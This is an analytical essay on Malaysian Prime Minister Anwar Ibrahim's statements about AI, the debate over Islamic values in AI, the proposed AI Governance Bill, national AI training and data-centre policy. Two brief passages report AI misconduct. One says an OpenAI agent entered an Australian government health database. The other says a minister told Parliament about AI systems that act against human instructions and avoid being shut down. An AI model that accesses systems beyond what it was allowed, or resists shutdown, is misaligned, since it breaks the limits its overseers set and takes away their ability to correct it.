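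Basri (2025), in *APEC MUST ENSURE PROGRESS IN AI MUST NOT COME AT EXPENSE OF*, quotes Anwar's summary of Heidegger, that the essence of technology lies in how it "reshapes our thinking, our behaviour and our sense of purpose". Anwar also took from Heidegger the warning that people can remain unfree whether they celebrate technology or reject it. The warning suits Anwar well because he has told religious audiences not to reject AI and business audiences not to embrace it uncritically. Heidegger's claim in the same essay that regarding technology as neutral is the worst mistake of all would have suited him even better.

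But Heidegger's view of technology is hard to reconcile with Anwar's. Heidegger thought the urge to master technology was itself part of the problem, and Anwar asks for mastery in almost every speech on the subject. He told APEC that Malaysia promotes AI and semiconductors "in an aggressive way", and the wider access and greener data centres he called for there are ways of managing technology. He did not tell APEC which parts of life Malaysia intends to stop treating as resources, which a Heideggerian would want to know.

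Four weeks later, he spoke at a mosque at the close of a gathering on hadith, the recorded sayings and acts of the Prophet. The Vibes' *Anwar urges moral foundation for Malaysia's technological rise* (2025) reported that he called for spiritual strength to balance technological and economic progress. The change of language may be sincere, since the general point about purpose is the same and a speaker may reasonably choose references his listeners know. He also doesn't simply flatter religious audiences. In Kerala he told Muslim scholars that their heritage teaches tolerance towards other faiths.

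However, some of what he says to Muslims does more than restate his general message in Islamic terms. "AI should respect human dignity" and "AI should learn from the *turath*" are different proposals, and a Buddhist or Christian Malaysian could accept the first and still ask whether the second applies to software in a child's school.

### The dispute of early 2025

That question became public in early 2025, after news that Anwar had urged developers to put Islamic values into AI. He had said something similar in Cairo the previous November. Bernama's *Young Muslims Must Be Trained To Incorporate Islamic Values In AI* (2024) reported that he wanted young Muslims to have both the religious and the technical knowledge to do it.

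In *Should AI Convert to Islam?*, the political anthropologist Lemière (2025) called the idea "deeply troubling". She drew a comparison with *The Handmaid's Tale*, Margaret Atwood's novel about a theocracy, but Anwar proposed nothing like that. Her much stronger point is that Muslims disagree about what Islam requires, so a developer who builds in "Islamic values" has to choose a version. Lemière wrote that Malaysia's religious authorities were becoming more powerful, and feared for the "fragile rights" of religious minorities. Muslims who disagree with official rulings would also have reason to worry.

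Rais Hussin, founder of the Malaysian think tank EMIR Research, published a defence that February, *Programming humanity* (Hussin, 2025). He argues that Islamic values here mean universal principles such as justice, compassion and human dignity. He cites *maqasid al-shariah*, the higher objectives of Islamic law, which prioritise human wellbeing, and *ijtihad*, independent reasoning that lets Islamic thought adapt to new circumstances. He asks why critics single out Islamic ethics when Christianity, Buddhism and Hinduism have also contributed to discussions of AI.

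The two lists of values are nearly identical, because Lemière wants AI to follow shared values "such as fairness, justice, and equality". Disagreement appears when a system has to apply these values. Suppose a father leaves RM90,000 to a son and a daughter, and they ask an AI system for a fair division. Equal shares would give each RM45,000. The classical Islamic rule would give the son RM60,000 and the daughter RM30,000, and its defenders call this fair because the son has a duty to support his family. Telling the system to be fair doesn't settle which answer it should offer first.

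This example supports Anwar on neutrality. Recommending either equal shares or the classical rule means taking a position, and even listing the options involves choosing how to describe them. Developers have already trained commercial chatbots to give some answers rather than others, whereas Lemière treats an AI system as a neutral tool until someone aligns it with an ideology. Anyone who objects to Islamic values in AI simply because they are values must also object to the existing systems.

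Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, made a weaker version of this case in August 2025 when he launched NurAI, a chatbot that the Malaysian company Zetrix AI built on Islamic values. In The Star's *Malaysia launches world's first syariah-compliant AI app* (2025), he says that the values of Western systems are "not necessarily in line with our way of life", and cites unnamed studies that found bias and errors about Islam. Bernama also reported his complaint that such systems quote unauthentic sources on matters of creed. Some of these complaints are about accuracy rather than values. If a model invents a saying of the Prophet, a secular developer should want to fix that error too.

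The same inheritance example supports Lemière's point about interpretation. A system could ask whether the family is Muslim, as a Malaysian lawyer would, but it would still have to decide what to tell a Muslim daughter who questions the rule. Hussin suggests training AI on the original texts of the Quran and hadith to reduce human bias. But people would still choose which hadith to include and which readings to reward. Hussin concedes that some religious leaders in Malaysia interpret texts "to suit their own agendas", and those leaders could influence the training.

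A later agreement made the worry more concrete. In September 2025, Zetrix AI (2025) announced that it had signed a letter of intent with the government, through the religious affairs arm of the Prime Minister's Department, to develop a framework for certifying AI as compliant with Islamic law. Anwar witnessed the signing. The announcement highlights JAKIM, the federal Department of Islamic Development, so a state religious body may help decide which answers count as compliant.

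Certification is harmless enough if it works like a halal food label, which tells Muslims what they are buying and leaves everyone else free to buy something different. It would be much harder to defend in a system people cannot avoid, such as a public school's tutoring program. Anwar's wording allows both readings. In June 2024, one report described him as speaking about what "Islamic countries" produce. Masilamany (2024), writing for a Catholic news agency in *Prime Minister Anwar backs AI based on Islamic values*, understood him to mean that Islamic principles would have to apply to AI use in Malaysia generally. A clear statement that religious certification will stay optional and will never govern public services for everyone would answer much of the criticism.

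### Which principle would change which design?

In his reported speeches from May 2024 to October 2026, Anwar never says which Islamic principle should change which design choice. The *turath* proposal specifies a source of data but not how the system should behave. In October 2026 he spoke of faith, morals and character, terms that apply better to the people who build AI than to anything they should build.

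A more specific standard could come from hadith scholars, who traditionally judge a report partly by the chain of people who passed it on. A developer could apply that standard by making a model give the source and accepted grading of every hadith it quotes, and omit any it cannot trace. A tester could then check 500 answers and count the failures.

The Quran also tells believers not to spy on one another. For the police and immigration systems Anwar mentioned in Perlis, this could mean barring software from searching private messages without a specific suspicion and a judge's permission. Non-Muslims would have as much reason as Muslims to welcome such a rule, and it would restrict Anwar's own government as well as foreign companies.

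## Do his government's policies match his principles?

His government's policies partly match his principles. The planned AI law would turn much of what Anwar says about human responsibility into legal duties, but it is late and defines harm badly. It contains little to support his suggestion that it would be more moral than Western laws. His government has given many people AI training, but its data-centre policy favours the kind of companies he warns about.

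### What the AI Governance Bill would do

Malaysia has had national guidelines on AI ethics since September 2024, but they are voluntary. The AI Governance Bill would create legal duties. On 10 July 2026 the National AI Office published a consultation paper on it and gave the public three weeks to reply. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) summarises the paper in detail.

The law would apply to any AI system sold, built or used in Malaysia, and to any system that a Malaysian organisation uses, even if it runs on a server abroad. Duties would fall on developers, who shape what a system can do, and on deployers, who decide how it operates. In the earlier welfare example, the company that trained the scoring model would be a developer and the welfare department a deployer. If the department retrained the model itself, it would become a developer too. Under the paper's proposals, personal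 use and systems that serve only national defence or security would be exempt.

Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and responsible handling of data. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the dignity principle rules out placing important decisions "entirely beyond human review", and the accountability principle keeps responsibility with identifiable people. This is close to what Anwar asked for in his Tokyo lecture. Two weeks later, his digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave Parliament an argument about accountability that was missing from the lecture. Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026) reports him saying that AI has no legal personality or moral responsibility, so the people and organisations behind it must answer for harm.

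The paper sorts AI systems into three tiers. It would ban any system built or used with intent to cause harm. A system that could cause harm without anyone intending it would be high-risk, and its developer and deployer would have to assess the risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and monitor its performance. Systems with no foreseeable harm would carry lighter duties. The paper has no complete list of high-risk uses, but *Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership, notes that the paper points to clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure.

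Much therefore depends on what counts as harm. The paper lists death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty, and breach of any written law. Cybersecurity professor Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab objects in The Star's *Evolving AI could outpace regulation, warn experts* (2026) that this could miss biased hiring systems and online misinformation, which don't injure anyone directly. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that "any written law" would include rules on how government bodies buy office supplies.

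Both objections are sound, because the last category depends on whether a law exists, not on how badly someone is hurt. A trivial breach counts, but a model that wrongly refuses aid to a poor family might not, unless the refusal also breaks a law. The paper calls its list a baseline, so the government could still add to it. A useful starting point is BSA's suggestion to treat AI as high-risk when it decides who gets a job, credit, housing, education, healthcare or insurance. That would cover the biased hiring system, and adding welfare would cover the family's case.

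BSA also wants to delete or greatly narrow the category of legal breaches, and deleting it would be a mistake. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database, the break-in itself injured nobody. Under Malaysia's proposal, a similar break-in would count as harm because it would breach computer crime law.

Developers and deployers would have to report failures, misuse, unexpected effects and near misses, and members of the public could complain directly. BSA points out that the paper sets no reporting thresholds or deadlines. Without them, a company might report every odd chatbot answer, or wait six months to report a serious failure. A new Central AI Authority would investigate incidents and issue directions. It could compel organisations to hand over records, and could delegate some powers to existing regulators, such as the central bank for finance.

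It is less clear what the family would get. In The Star's report, the lawyer Thulasy Suppiah says that people should know when AI has influenced a decision about them, and should have an explanation, a human review and a remedy. The accountability principle mentions only "due regard" for redress, which is not a right the family could enforce. Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2026) reports that a deputy minister went further in January, telling Parliament that the Bill would impose a statutory duty of care, which could help an injured person sue a careless company. Neither law firm's summary of the July paper mentions that duty. Medical Protection, a doctors' organisation, asks in *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step, but more clarity needed* for clear rules on who is liable when a defective system harms a patient.

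### Who would check the government?

Anwar's "piratisation" story was about the state failing to follow its own procedures, so the law has to bind ministries as well as companies. The proposal looks fairly good on this point, because it does not exempt government departments, and the government makes most welfare decisions. By contrast, the Personal Data Protection Act of 2010 exempted the federal and state governments.

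The security exemption is the weak point. Ainuddin accepts the need for one but warns that a vague exemption could shield surveillance tools and facial recognition from oversight. The paper's limit to systems used solely for defence or security should help, since a camera network that police also use to catch shoplifters would not qualify. But the limit will do little if the agency that runs a system decides whether it qualifies. Thulasy suggests a better rule, that an agency may keep a system secret from the public but must still answer for it.

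The regulator's independence also matters. Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), a civil-society report, called for an independent AI safety oversight body and a registry of AI systems. So far, the government has built its institutions inside the executive. AI Malaysia took over from the National AI Office in July 2026, before the consultation on the Bill closed. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), the government is developing an AI Safety Institute under AI Malaysia to test systems, assess their risks and set safety standards.

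Putting experts in one place makes sense for a country that has few of them. But AI Malaysia also has to help make the country an AI Nation by 2030, so the institute's testers may have to report problems with projects their own organisation supports. Publishing every test result would reduce that conflict.

The government takes one danger more seriously than Anwar does in his speeches. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports that in October 2026 Gobind told Parliament about AI systems that act against human instructions and avoid being shut down. He cited reports from the AI company Anthropic and gave this danger as a reason for the AI governance Bill.

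### From "nearly complete" to 2027

In November 2025 Gobind said the drafting of the Bill was almost finished, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025). On 9 February 2026 he expected it to reach Parliament that year, as Bernama's *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes* (2026) reported. Two weeks later Anwar told Parliament that the Bill was "still at an early stage of drafting". By September the deadline had moved to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In October Lee and Tan's *Gobind* (2026) reported that the government would table the Bill early in 2027. On 24 November Gobind was still telling Parliament what it would do.

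Gobind's description of the law as nearly complete in November contradicts Anwar's description of it as at an early stage in February. Perhaps Gobind meant the ministry's policy proposals and Anwar meant the legal text, but BSA still described the consultation as "pre-drafting" in July. Anwar explained in February that the approach was new for Malaysia and for most countries, and that a parliamentary select committee should examine it. That is a fair reason to take time, and CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* notes that the European Union spent about three years negotiating its AI Act.

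Meanwhile, organisations are using AI without the new safeguards. The Sun reported in June 2026 that 71% of Malaysian banks had at least one AI application. BSA also wants a grace period of at least 12 to 18 months after the detailed rules appear. If the government published those rules in January 2028, an 18-month grace period would end in July 2029, only months before the AI Nation target year.

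The delay would be worthwhile if the government used it to publish the draft law for comment, as BSA asks. The public has not yet had a chance to comment on the most important part, the practical requirements, because the July paper leaves most of them to later regulations and codes.

### A more moral law than the West's?

On 24 February 2026 an MP, Rodziah Ismail, asked Anwar how the Bill would deal with copyright. He said that existing copyright law already covered the issue and needed proper enforcement. The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026) also quotes him as saying that moral and ethical considerations would receive "special attention". He said this might differ from Western practice, which he thought concentrated on technical and legal questions. Twentytwo13's *Existing Copyright Act to be enforced alongside new AI Governance Bill* (2026) reports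 a more tentative statement, that he believed the drafters would give ethics this attention.

The July paper partly matches his principles. It starts with human dignity and says that AI governance must not reduce people to "mere data points", which fits his Tokyo lecture well. It also proposes writing general moral principles into the law, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves most of its ethical principles to the preamble and makes specific rules binding.

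But these ideas are not new to the West. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with human dignity, and EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 2018. The Malaysian proposal also resembles the EU Act in its risk tiers, central authority and duties that increase with risk. CyberPeace, an online safety organisation, suggests that Malaysia's drafters studied the EU's work. The government's tender for help with the drafting, MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*, asked for a law "aligned with global best practices".

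Borrowing from EU law leaves little to support Anwar's contrast with the West, although there is nothing wrong with borrowing a good law, and in Nilai he recommended borrowing selectively. The EU's law is also stricter on one moral question. It bans certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, even when the operator means well, whereas Malaysia's ban would apply only if the operator intended harm. A welfare department that added the "social credits" from Anwar's 2022 book to its scoring model would presumably intend no harm, so the Malaysian ban would not apply.

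Neither law firm's summary mentions Islam or the six Madani values. That should reassure critics such as Lemière, who feared that religious authorities would decide how AI behaves. Hussin could reasonably reply that dignity and accountability are Islamic values. But a secular European could have written the same list, so some other feature of the Bill would have to justify what Anwar told Parliament.

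The government's later plans for children come closer to Anwar's moral concerns. The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026) reported that in October the Digital Ministry said developers of children's chatbots would have to include risk assessments and filters against harmful content. In November, according to Xinhua, Gobind warned that children could become emotionally dependent on AI companions, and said his ministry would work with the ministries for health and for women and families. This is a practical response to Anwar's worry about machines that offer comfort "without knowing grief". It is not unique to Malaysia, since California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025.

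### A million people trained

The AI for Rakyat course is the government's clearest success on inclusion, at least in numbers. One million people completed it within six months of its launch in January 2024, according to MyDIGITAL's *One Million Malaysians Successfully Complete ‘AI Untuk Rakyat’ Self-learning Online Programme*. The target had been one year. A million people is about 3% of the population. In July 2026 Anwar announced modules on AI safety, online security and AI agents. Only people who complete the courses will qualify for the free AI subscriptions, according to Daily Express (2026).

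Microsoft runs much of the other training. Technology Record's *Malaysia expands national AI partnership with Microsoft through Microsoft Elevate initiative* reports that an earlier programme trained 800,000 people in AI, and that a new one, which Microsoft runs with the National AI Office, reached 80,000 in its pilot phase. Some people may have joined more than one programme, so adding the totals could count them twice.

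These figures measure only how many people the programme reaches. A four-hour course can teach someone what a chatbot is, but the certificate doesn't show whether she can spot a false answer six months later or whether her shop earns more. Online courses also favour people who already have a good connection and some free time. Requiring the course before granting a subscription reasonably encourages people to learn before they use the tools, but it gives the same group a second advantage. To test Anwar's promise about the digital divide, the government could publish completion rates by district and retest a sample of learners after six months.

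Some programmes go to people who would not find an online course by themselves. The government runs about a thousand community internet centres, called NADI, many of them in rural areas. MyDIGITAL's *Rakyat Digital Outreach Empowers PUSPEN Dengkil Participants with Essential Digital Skills* (2026) describes a session for people at a drug rehabilitation centre. Schools still have more to do to teach pupils about the risks of AI. When an MP from Sarawak asked about this in October 2026, Gobind said his ministry was ready to work with others to coordinate learning modules.

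The 2026 budget supports small businesses partly through tax deductions, which limits whom it can help. Bernama reported that Anwar proposed an additional 50% tax deduction for approved training in AI and cybersecurity. A small company that spends RM10,000 on a course could deduct another RM5,000 from its taxable income, saving RM750 if it pays tax at 15%. A village shop with no taxable profit would save nothing that year, though it probably needs the help more. A training voucher would also help businesses like the shop.

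### Foreign companies and data centres

Anwar has warned about a handful of global technology companies, but his government still courts them. It opened talks with OpenAI on talent and education as it began consulting on the Bill, according to Twentytwo13's *Malaysia maps AI future through international partnerships, new legislation*. Besides Microsoft's US$2.2 billion, Amazon announced investments in Malaysia worth US$6.2 billion in 2024, Google US$2 billion and Oracle more than US$6.5 billion.

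The government defends its policies by arguing that digital sovereignty does not require isolation. In October 2026 Gobind told Parliament that Malaysia should be "pragmatic" about controlling data, with safeguards proportionate to the risk, and should stay open to trade. That is sensible for a country of Malaysia's size, but it would be more convincing if the government set a test for which kinds of dependence are acceptable. For example, a ministry could use a foreign model only if it could move to another supplier within a year without losing its records.

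The new law would give Malaysia some power over foreign developers, but CyberPeace doubts that the country could easily enforce it against a company with no presence there. The regulator could instead order a Malaysian hospital to stop using the company's system. This might work, but the hospital would bear much of the burden of a fault it did not create. Thulasy similarly warns against leaving all the responsibility with local users.

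The main domestic alternative is a "sovereign AI cloud", a computing service under Malaysian control. Anwar allocated RM2 billion (about US$470 million) to it in the 2026 budget. A year later, Gobind described it as planned under the 2027 budget. A sovereign cloud can protect sensitive government data, but if a ministry runs an American model on it, the American developer has still chosen how the model answers, which was Anwar's complaint in Perlis.

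It is hard to tell how much the government spends on Malaysian AI models. TechNode Global reports that the 2026 budget gave nearly RM5.9 billion to research, development and commercialisation across ministries, but that sum isn't only for AI. Anwar also announced a research centre for "culturally aware AI" with Multimedia University, which fits his argument about values more closely. A private company developed the Malaysian model ILMU.

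His data-centre policy is harder to reconcile with his principles. In February 2026, less than four months after he called for greener data centres at APEC, an opposition MP asked him in Parliament about the electricity and water that AI data centres consume. Anwar acknowledged that the use of both had increased significantly. He said that nearly two years earlier the government had restricted approvals for new data centres unrelated to AI, and that it more readily approved projects that advanced AI and high technology.

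The rule limits data centres by purpose rather than by how much power or water they use, so it is not mainly an environmental limit. A wasteful AI data centre could get approval while an efficient one for ordinary storage did not. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, as much as about 209,000 homes that each use 350 kilowatt-hours a month. The rule also tends to help large foreign technology companies, since they are the ones with the money to build big AI facilities.

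Anwar answered that official projections showed enough capacity for new applications over the next one to two years. He added that energy standards might not belong in the AI Governance Bill, and that existing or amended energy laws could cover them. This second point is reasonable, since an AI regulator has no special knowledge of power stations. But a projection of one to two years is a weak answer from a government that defines sustainability with later generations in mind, because a data centre approved this year could still be drawing power and water in twenty years. A better approval rule would cap electricity and water use per unit of computing and require each operator to publish what it uses.
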